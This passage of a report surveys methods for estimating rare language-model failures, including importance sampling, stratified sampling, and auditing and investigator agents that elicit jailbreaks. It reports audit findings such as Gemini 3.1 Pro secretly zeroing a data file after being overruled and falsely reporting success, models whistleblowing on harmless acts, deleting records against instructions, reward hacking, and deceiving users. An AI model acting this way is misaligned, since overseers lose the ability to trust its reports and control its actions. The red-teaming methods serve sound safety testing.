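Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted each ALE batch by importance sampling, which shows where the two approaches disagree. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count for five cases in which the model wrote a complete function. The last column gives the share of real failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

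| Task and version | Line from one batch | Reweighting the same batch | Real failures also seen in amplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| YAML file conversion, step 8 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| YAML file conversion, step 9 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, earlier version | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Checking text input, later version | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

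Reweighting works well when the amplified model fails in the same ways as the target. When it doesn't, the estimate can be too low by a factor of nearly 80, as in the first row. The 95% range for that estimate is only 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, because it is based on the sampled failures and can't account for failures missing from the sample.

In the YAML task, for example, fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe function for loading files. In the direct counts for steps 8 and 9, every response that still failed the security test used the safe function but didn't handle one type of error. Reversing the training brings back a different mistake, using the unsafe function.

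The line came closer than reweighting in all three YAML and encryption cases with little overlap. That may be partly luck, since the line's slope also comes from the amplified model's failures. A tester can't check the overlap without finding the target model's failures, which takes the large number of samples these methods are meant to avoid.

### Giving promising answers more attempts

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies how many continuations each partial answer receives and leaves the model unchanged. The method comes from simulations of protein binding.

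1. The tester starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and lets the model write the first few tokens.
2. The method groups similar beginnings. Suppose 990 look like refusals and 10 look as if the model might comply.
3. It draws 500 beginnings from each group, copying some and dropping others. Each group keeps its total weight, so the 500 promising copies have a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002 each.
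4. The model continues all 1,000 answers, and the method regroups them at regular intervals. At the end, the weights of the harmful answers add up to the estimated probability.

If one in 100 promising beginnings leads to a harmful answer, the 500 copies will produce about five, with a total weight of 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling of 1,000 answers would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one. The saving would be roughly 30-fold if all the promising beginnings were equally risky.

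The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the beginnings, because copying and dropping leave each beginning's expected weight unchanged, but poor grouping wastes samples. Liu and colleagues found that judging an answer's harmfulness from its first few words gives little information, so their best versions group beginnings by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's scores later.

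The measured savings were small. The researchers had TinyStories-33M, a model with only 33 million parameters, continue a children's story, and estimated how often the result was toxic. About a million plain samples included 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of their method was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling, and another was no better. Grouping by the judge's score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling.

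Averaged over repeated runs, the best version's estimate differed from the plain-sampling rate by only 4%, but the standard deviation across runs was larger than the rate itself. The plain-sampling rate is also uncertain by about 28% because it is based on 13 stories. The method's clearest advantage was that, with 14,336 answers per run, it returned zero only about 3% of the time, while plain sampling would do so about 84% of the time.

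The researchers also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. Judging by the spread of its estimates, it would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. A tiny story model is very different from the safety-trained models in the original experiments, so this result doesn't disprove the 10- to 20-fold saving, but developers shouldn't assume the same saving on a new task.

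On three StrongREJECT queries with Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues report smaller average errors for their new method than for two methods that use proposal models. But these failures were common, with rates from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two most common failures, the spread of the results suggests that plain sampling with the same 1,024 answers would have done about as well. For the rarest, the new method seems to have been several times more efficient than plain sampling, although that estimate is based on five runs.

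Sampling from the unchanged model is an advantage if the definition of failure later becomes broader. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate more than sixfold. When they reused the old samples, the estimates from their activation-based versions were within about 2% of the new rate on average, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low. That method's proposal model had rarely produced the milder answers that now counted as failures.

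### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Lowest rate checked | Measured saving | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 1 to 14 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | 10- to 20-fold | Find a steering direction, then tune the proposal model on labelled answers |
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of the model and a less safe variant | 4 billion | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking only | Up to 30-fold, for ranking | Obtain the variant, then scan α for each query |
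| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of two versions | 8 billion | A few in 100,000 | About a quarter to a third of the labels used by tuned importance sampling | Scan α with unlabelled answers |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers, plus activations for the best results | 33 million to 8 billion | About 1 in 100,000 on the smallest model | 2.2-fold at best on the story task above | Choose how and when to group answers |

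The savings were measured on different tasks and in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For a developer who has just fine-tuned a model against a known failure, ALE has the best evidence that its estimated rates are accurate, though only for short pieces of code. For harmful requests, importance sampling has the most direct support. Reporting a second estimate based on different assumptions, as ALE does, is sensible with any of these methods, because a large difference between the two estimates would reveal some errors that the margin of error misses.

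None of these studies checked an estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate, although doing so would be affordable with a small model. Ten million rollouts of a single query would yield about ten failures at that rate and cost around $840 at the price Broadwater reported.

The largest model tested has about 14 billion parameters, and none of the experiments covered long reasoning or agentic tasks. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and conversations, but the weights can vary more when outputs are longer. σ would have to be 0.02 for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning to match the 0.10 row in the table of 200-token answers. Conversations also need a simulated user, whose replies may differ from those of real people.

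Each method also needs a way to make the failure more common or to recognise when an unfinished answer is likely to end in it. Steering a model away from refusing can reveal how often it would explain a phishing email, but it probably wouldn't make wrong medicine doses more frequent. These methods don't help with the misspelt medicine, because the difficulty there is finding the query.

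## How can failure-prone queries be oversampled without biasing the estimate?

The methods in the previous section change how a model answers one query. A tester can instead change which queries the model receives, running more of those likely to cause failures and then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. The simplest version is stratified sampling, which pollsters use to question enough members of small groups.

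### A group with 0.1% of traffic and 90% of failures

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, and a classifier sorts queries into two groups. The risky group makes up 0.1% of traffic and holds 90% of the failures. Its failure rate is therefore 9 in 10,000, while the rate in the rest of the traffic is about one in 10 million. The tester measures the failure rate in each group separately and multiplies it by the group's share of traffic:

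overall rate = 0.001 × (rate in the risky group) + 0.999 × (rate in the rest)

The risky group's failure rate has a weight of 0.1% in the overall estimate no matter how heavily the tester samples that group, so the estimate is correct on average.

To measure this rate with a standard error of 10%, stratified sampling takes about 12 million rollouts instead of 100 million. About 1 million come from the risky group and 11 million from the rest, because failures in the safer group are as hard to find as before. The best division gives each group rollouts in proportion to its share of traffic times the square root of its failure rate. A query in the risky group is about 9,000 times as likely to fail as one outside it, but the tester should sample the group only about 95 times as heavily.

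How much oversampling reduces the number of test queries needed depends on what share of the failures is in the risky group. If the group has a share w of traffic and a share c of failures, oversampling can reduce the number of queries by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (√(wc) + √((1 − w)(1 − c)))². The table shows this maximum factor for a group with 0.1% of traffic.

| Share of failures in the risky group | Share of rollouts it should get | Saving over plain sampling |
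|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.9-fold |
| 90% | 9% | 8-fold |
| 99% | 24% | 58-fold |
| 99.9% | 50% | 250-fold |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000-fold |

A tester has to guess the groups' failure rates in advance from a small trial. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The classifier's mistakes don't bias it either, because each group consists of whatever the classifier puts there. Each group's share of traffic does have to be right, but the tester can measure it by running the classifier on millions of logged queries without generating any answers.

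These savings apply to measuring a rate. Finding a single failure takes about 1,100 rollouts from the risky group, compared with a million from ordinary traffic. Oversampling doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed to rule out a rate unless the tester assumes that one group is safe. If a test finds no failures, any that exist could all be in the group the tester sampled least relative to its size. For a given number of rollouts, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore lowest when each group gets its share of ordinary traffic, as in plain sampling.

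### When the failures are in the "safe" group

A classifier that looks for requests about weapons or self-harm would label the question about the misspelt medicine as routine. Suppose the true failure rate is again one in a million, but 90% of the failures come from such routine-looking questions and only 10% from the group the classifier flags as risky. A tester who trusts the classifier runs 990,000 rollouts on the risky group and 10,000 on the rest.

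The risky group produces about 99 failures, while the other 10,000 rollouts have less than a 1% chance of producing any. About 99 times in 100, the test therefore gives a failure rate of one in 10 million with a relative standard error of 10%. This estimate is ten times too low, and the small standard error makes it look reliable. In the remaining tests, a single failure in the thinly sampled group raises the estimate to about one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but hardly any single test gives an estimate close to the true rate.

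To avoid being misled, the tester can report a separate upper bound on the failure rate in the supposedly safe group. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean rollouts from that group are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the overall estimate. If the tester skips the group, the estimate is no longer correct even on average.

### Predicting failures from weaker versions

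A tester can also train a model to predict each query's chance of failure, instead of sorting queries into two groups. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to two simulated agents at DeepMind. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints.

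The main difficulty was getting enough failures to learn from. The humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training had taken 300,000. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on data from earlier stages of training, when the agents failed more often. This works if the weaker versions fail in the same kinds of situations as the final one. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final agent fails, as long as it ranks the situations well.

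To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws starting conditions from their normal distribution and accepts each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. The tester runs the agent only on the accepted conditions and weights each failure by the inverse of its acceptance probability. This is importance sampling applied to queries, with the same square root as in the two-group example. A chatbot developer could use the procedure on logged conversations. The tester needs only the acceptance probabilities, whereas ordinary importance sampling requires the probability of each query under real use, which nobody can calculate.

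| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure | 1,000 reduced to 5 | 110,000 reduced to 33 |
| Time to find one failure, including training the predictor | 2.7 hours reduced to 6 minutes | 77 hours reduced to 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% probability | 11,000 reduced to 750 | 510,000 reduced to 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues highlight median reductions of 198-fold and 3,100-fold in the number of episodes needed to find one failure. The reductions in time are 27-fold and 61-fold once the predictor's training is included. Estimating the failure rate took about 15 and 34 times fewer episodes, because the tester then has to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

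They also tried rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training, much as OpenAI reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For a typical humanoid agent, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One of the five humanoid agents didn't fail in any of its old situations, although it could still fail in others. An agent may learn to handle the cases it has seen without losing the underlying weakness.

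If the predictor gives a dangerous situation too low a score, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling, and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the testing effort, but it offers limited protection against very rare failures. In the medicine example, 500,000 ordinary rollouts would have only a 36% chance of including at least one of the failures that the classifier missed.

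### Accelerated road tests

Developers of self-driving cars have applied the same idea to traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments and otherwise drive normally. They report that this greatly reduces the number of test miles needed without biasing the estimate.

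According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, the team's later version removed long uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. The team tested a real car among simulated traffic on highway and urban tracks, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal driving. If the same speedup applied to fatal accidents, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. A hundred cars could drive the larger distance in less than five days.

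That comparison is optimistic because the estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. If real drivers create a hazard that the simulation leaves out, reweighting cannot account for it. Complicated situations are also harder to reweight, for the same reason as long answers. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in these situations, and that many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead select recorded drives, aiming to represent normal driving and cover high-risk cases.

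### Failures that cluster in one multiplication

Language models' mistakes can also be concentrated in a few queries. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned nine school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, each giving about 100,000 versions. They had three small models answer each version several times, and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of one model, gpt-oss-20b, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

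The researchers applied the cross-entropy method to the names and numbers in each template, as Angell and colleagues had done to tune their proposal model. Over ten rounds, the method samples the names and numbers that appear in failures more often. The final distribution includes a fixed share of ordinary sampling, between 10% and 50%, to guard against missed regions. With a 10% share, no failure can count for more than ten times its weight in ordinary sampling.

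The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solving a fruit-harvesting problem by a vote over 16 answers. Almost all the failures in this case involved the multiplication 35 × 43, which appears in one version out of 540. This resembles the last row of the two-group table, where a tiny group holds every failure. Across the 52 combinations of model, problem and number of votes tested with a 10% share of ordinary sampling, the second-highest saving was 17-fold and the median was a little under threefold.

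Savings also tended to grow with the number of votes, since voting removes chance errors and leaves systematic ones. On the fruit problem, Gemini's saving was only 1.06-fold with four votes. Chatbot users normally get a single answer, so the smaller savings with fewer votes are probably more relevant to them.

Despite their paper's title, the lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured was 17 in 100,000, whereas five-nines reliability requires one in 100,000. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and problem produced no failures, and the researchers left these out of the comparison. Those are the pairs that might have reached five nines, but the cross-entropy method needs some observed failures to identify which queries to oversample. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for this reason and learned from the failures of weaker agents instead.

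The measurements can still distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

### Estimating rare outputs from gradients and activations

Ordinary text, unlike a template, does not list the features that might matter. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, is the first systematic comparison of methods for this harder case. The methods estimate how likely a random input is to make a model output one particular token next. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random Python tokens beginning with "if", and the model always picked its most likely token.

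To obtain reference values, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution through each model. For each distribution, they then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use roughly 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. The reference values for the rarest tokens are rough, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

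Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target's score on average, and increases the sampling probability of tokens that raise it. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

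The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without needing an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more complex one splits the activations just before the output into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

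Wu and Hilton report errors on a logarithmic scale. The table shows them as factors, so an entry of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 5.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
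| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method on all three models, but it needed new samples for every target token, while the activation methods reused one set for all tokens. Checking 256 tokens by importance sampling therefore took at least 256 times as many model calls as the activation methods. Wu and Hilton also expect importance sampling to fail when triggering inputs are very hard to find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

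These experiments differ greatly from testing a deployed chatbot. The models had at most four layers, and each failure was a single token, which a developer could simply block. Each input token was drawn independently, unlike the words of a real message, so each input's probability could be calculated, as both importance sampling methods require.

### Scoring estimates of zero

The errors in the table would be larger without a correction that a real tester couldn't make. Many estimates were exactly zero, which is infinitely wrong on a logarithmic scale, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output using the known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

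∫ (t − q) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times that for the overestimate.

The choice of α changes which method looks best. With equal penalties, a new method that gradually moves sampled activations towards the target token did better than the recombined activations on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, and about equally well on the 2-layer model. With α = 2, the recombined activations did better because their estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer an overestimate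 to a false zero, but someone choosing which of many failures to repair might not.

### A query distribution without model internals

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only a model's responses. It uses its own distribution to avoid the problem of calculating a query's probability. The tester draws 200 random numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the space that another, openly available model uses to represent tokens. The nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt, so small changes in the numbers give similar prompts.

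RareTrap then approaches the failure in stages. To estimate how often a response reaches 20,000 tokens, the tester runs 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. The tester then makes 900 new prompts through small changes to the numbers underlying those 100, accepting only changes that keep the response at least as long as the shortest of the 100. Each stage reaches responses ten times rarer than the last. If 300 of the 1,000 responses in the fourth set reach 20,000 tokens, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

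The researchers tested ten open-weight models for overlong and repetitive responses, and two commercial models for overlong responses only. With the same prompt distribution, the estimated share of overlong responses among the open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. At the highest reasoning settings tested, it was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude estimate used 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have found about one overlong response.

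In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the margin of error. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. The estimates also changed by a factor of up to about 60 when a different model supplied the token space. They are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but they don't predict how often users will see a failure, and the researchers don't claim they do.

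The staged search also needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to failure. Length works for overlong responses, since a 5,000-token response is partway to a 20,000-token one. There may be no similar intermediate stages to score when the failure is a wrong dose for the misspelt medicine.

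## How do auditing agents find failures, and at what cost?

An auditing agent is a language model that invents a scenario, plays the user and adapts its approach to each reply from the target model. This makes it a form of targeted search. Unlike all the methods so far, it does not need a supply of queries, such as logged conversations, a template or a formula that generates prompts.

### From an instruction to a scored conversation

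The best-documented auditing agent is Petri, a free tool that Anthropic introduced in *Petri* (2025). Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is now in its third version, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one example, in which the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans.

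1. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's system prompt, declares any tools the target may use, and sends the first message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.
2. The target replies. It sees only the system prompt, the messages and the tools.
3. The auditor reads the reply and writes the next message. If the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real code runs.
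4. If the target declines, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try again, perhaps by leaving out the savings and asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target keeps no record of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
5. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy and cites messages as evidence.

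The judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how plausible the set-up looked. These checks matter because auditors make mistakes. When Anthropic used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor in the first version, the model confused itself with the target about 10% of the time.

Rollback helps the auditor find a failure, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the target has a 5% chance of failing at one point in a conversation. An auditor that tries eight branches from that point has a 34% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if it doesn't adjust its approach between branches. The share of audits that contain a failure therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the auditor makes.

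### From one behaviour to a hundred scenarios

Petri works best with detailed seed instructions, which someone has to write. Bloom, a companion tool, needs only a description of the behaviour to test, such as "the model resists being shut down". Bloom works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A language model first writes an analysis of how the behaviour might arise, then invents scenarios that could bring it out. An auditor plays through each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its length limit. Finally, a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarises the whole set, including which strategies worked.

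Bloom now runs on top of Petri. It turns the description into seed instructions and a scoring scale, then passes them to Petri's auditor and judge, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| The tester supplies | Seed instructions for particular scenarios | A description of one behaviour |
| Scenarios | Written by the tester | Generated by a language model, then open to editing |
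| Scoring | More than 35 ready-made dimensions, or the tester's own | A scale generated for the behaviour |
| Best suited to | Exploring, or testing a specific scenario | Studying one behaviour in depth and comparing models |

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The original version of Bloom left out rollback to avoid steering conversations that way. The current version uses Petri's auditor, so a tester who quotes an elicitation rate should check whether the auditor could roll back conversations.

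Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging users' delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Even if one model showed no failures in 300 conversations, that would only rule out failure rates above 1%, and only for scenarios like those Bloom generated.

### What the audits found

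Anthropic's first published Petri audit used 111 seed instructions and five auditor models, which gave 555 conversations with each of 14 target models. Five judges scored every conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for deceiving users without being prompted to, followed closely by Grok-4 and Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best overall results.

In the audit, models acting as company agents also sometimes tried to report their employer to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Ordinary chat logs would seldom contain a scenario like this, because the model needs access to internal documents and a way to send messages. An auditing agent has an advantage over replayed traffic here because it can test uses that are still rare or don't exist yet.

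For the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, Anthropic used auditing agents to test for behaviors including scheming and self-preservation. A joint exercise with OpenAI found reward hacking and whistleblowing.

Later work looked more closely at single scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to place models in a fictional AI laboratory where the project leader had overruled their objection to an experiment. In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros, which cancelled the experiment's effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

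The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, for 240 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes interfered openly.

Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but they give only a rough estimate of its rate. Gemini's 11 hidden changes are consistent with a true rate from 34% to 74% in this scenario. A model that made no hidden changes in 20 runs could still make them up to 14% of the time.

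The same scenario can also produce opposite failures. In another test, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and concealing a payment to himself. In one run, it sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and later removed the payment from the records. In a second run, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop. A tester who ran the scenario once would have seen only one of these responses.

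### Sorting hits into failure types

A successful search can produce thousands of transcripts, many of which show the same fault. In *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), the non-profit research laboratory Transluce reduced more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models to about 1,300 patterns. Each transcript began with a single user message.

The researchers used two search methods. One used access to the model to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts without that access. The researchers then grouped similar successful prompts into patterns and sampled many new answers to estimate how often each pattern produced the behaviour. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

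Some patterns produced the behaviour in 1% of answers and others did so consistently. The catalogue probably contains few much rarer cases. If a search tries a prompt only a few times, a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers will nearly always produce no failures, so the search will discard it.

Searches also find answers that the judge scores wrongly. The first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. In a random sample, such errors appear only as often as the answers that cause them, but a search that favours high scores will produce more and more of those answers. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people label the transcripts that the search found, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the labels. This has to happen during the search, because a judge that worked well on ordinary conversations may still make mistakes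 on answers that only a search finds.

### Rewarding near misses

Petri's auditor adapts within an audit but starts over with the next seed instruction. A tester can instead train an auditor, so that each attempt improves later ones. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for this. An investigator model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge's score is the reward for training the investigator by reinforcement learning.

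Rare failures provide very little signal for this kind of training. If one prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and another has a one-in-10,000 chance, both will almost certainly score zero, so the investigator can't learn that the second is 100 times better.

Transluce's investigator agents of June 2025 used the propensity bound (PRBO). *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method samples answers from a modified target model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts the reward for how likely the original target would have been to give those answers. This is close to importance sampling, with the modified target as the proposal model.

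For a judge that answers only yes or no, a bound of this kind is

log P ≥ log s + average of log(p/q) over the failing answers

where P is the prompt's elicitation probability, s is the share of the proposal model's answers that fail, and p and q are an answer's probabilities under the target and the proposal model. Importance sampling averages the weights p/q themselves. The bound averages their logarithms, and an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality.

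Suppose half of the proposal model's answers fail, and four failing answers have weights of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling estimates the elicitation probability at about 1.3 in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the first answer. The bound gives 5 in 100,000, 25 times lower. Without the first answer in the sample, the importance sampling estimate would have been 38 times lower, but the bound would have been less than five times lower. This makes the bound a steadier reward. It also rises as a prompt gets closer to working, even when the original target has never failed.

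This is only a lower bound on the target's failure rate, and an upper bound would be more useful for a safety test. A high value shows that the target fails at least that often on the prompt, apart from sampling error. But the value can be low even if the prompt is unsafe, because the proposal model may have failed in different ways from the target.

Burzyński and colleagues trained some investigators on the bound and others directly on the judge's scores, using eight prohibited behaviours, and tested them on 39 others. Against Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, investigators trained on the bound succeeded in 60% of attempts and those trained directly on the scores in 7%. Against a second target, the rates were much closer, at 63% and 56% respectively.

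The bound worked much less well when each investigator trained on a single difficult behaviour. Only a few runs had any success, and investigators often still refused to write the prompts. The researchers' own method, which trains against a series of targets with gradually stronger safeguards, had a higher average success rate in all 12 comparisons. So optimisation can help greatly, but the gain depends on the target and on what else the investigator learns from.

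### Keeping the prompts realistic

An optimised prompt is most useful to a developer if a user might write something similar. In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce says it trains its agents to write realistic prompts in natural language. This rules out the strings of meaningless characters that some attacks use, but a well-written question can still combine details that no real user would.

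Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the investigator gets a reward for any wording that works. Burzyński and colleagues use a common restraint, a penalty for moving too far from the investigator's original behaviour. If the original model writes ordinary prose, the penalty discourages gibberish, but it doesn't measure whether users ask the questions the investigator writes.

A tester can learn more about how broad a failure is by changing one feature at a time in a prompt that triggers it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce describes preliminary work of this kind, using features that its investigators have found. A failure that persists through most changes probably affects a broad group of queries, while real users may never encounter one that disappears when a single odd detail is removed.

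### Exaggerating what training changed

A developer who has just trained a new version can look for failures that the training introduced. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, proposed model diff amplification for this purpose in 2025. For each possible next token, it calculates

amplified logit = logit after training + α × (logit after training − logit before training)

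Suppose training raised the chance that an answer begins with a harmful phrase from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the method applies the same hundredfold increase again, so about one amplified answer in 100 begins with that phrase. The developer can then expect to see the change by sampling a few hundred amplified answers.

The Amplify, Locate, Estimate method uses the same kind of calculation in the opposite direction, to bring back a known failure that training suppressed. Model diff amplification is more useful for discovery because it is for failures that nobody has described yet. However, it doesn't amplify a failure that was equally common before the training. It also changes only the answers, so the developer still has to supply a query that can trigger the failure.

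### Revising the questions and tilting the answers

BLOOM-WILT (2026) adds optimisation to both sides of a Bloom conversation. On the auditor's side, a method called G-PAIR generates several conversations for each scenario. Before each new attempt, the auditor sees some of the earlier transcripts and their scores, then revises its opening message and strategy.

The other part, LogitTilt, changes how the target model chooses its words. At each token, it calculates the model's normal probabilities, then calculates them again with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour and the opening words of a suitable answer. It samples from a blend of the two that favours tokens likely under both, and excludes any token whose normal probability is below a set floor.

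In its developers' tests, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour when both used the same amount of computing. The tests covered four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, including political bias, dangerous medical advice and a harmless fixation on goblins. Each test had 100 scenarios of three exchanges.

The largest published breakdown is for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. The second column shows the judge's average score, converted to a percentage. The third column shows the average probability that the unmodified target gave to each token of its answers.

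| Method | Average score for the behaviour | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt per scenario | 23.5% | 50.4% |
| Bloom, best of several attempts | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| With revised questions (G-PAIR) | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| With tilted answers (LogitTilt) | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| With both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100.0% | 56.0% |

The rise from 51% to 100% is a rise in the average score, from about 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Bloom's 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of its conversations contained a failure. That figure also comes from keeping the best of several attempts, which scored more than twice as high as a single attempt.

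Almost all of BLOOM-WILT's gain in this case came from tilting the answers. Revising the questions raised the score by 15 percentage points without modifying the target, which is clearer evidence that a better auditor can find more failures. The tilted model misbehaved, but it had been partly instructed to. Whether this reveals anything about the original model depends on how likely that model was to give the same answers without tilting.

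LogitTilt also needs access to token probabilities, so it won't work on a service that returns only text. And it needs a model that misbehaves when asked. LogitTilt's developers suspect that Gemma-4-E4B doesn't meet this condition on self-harm, because it refuses even with the special prompt.

### What an audit costs

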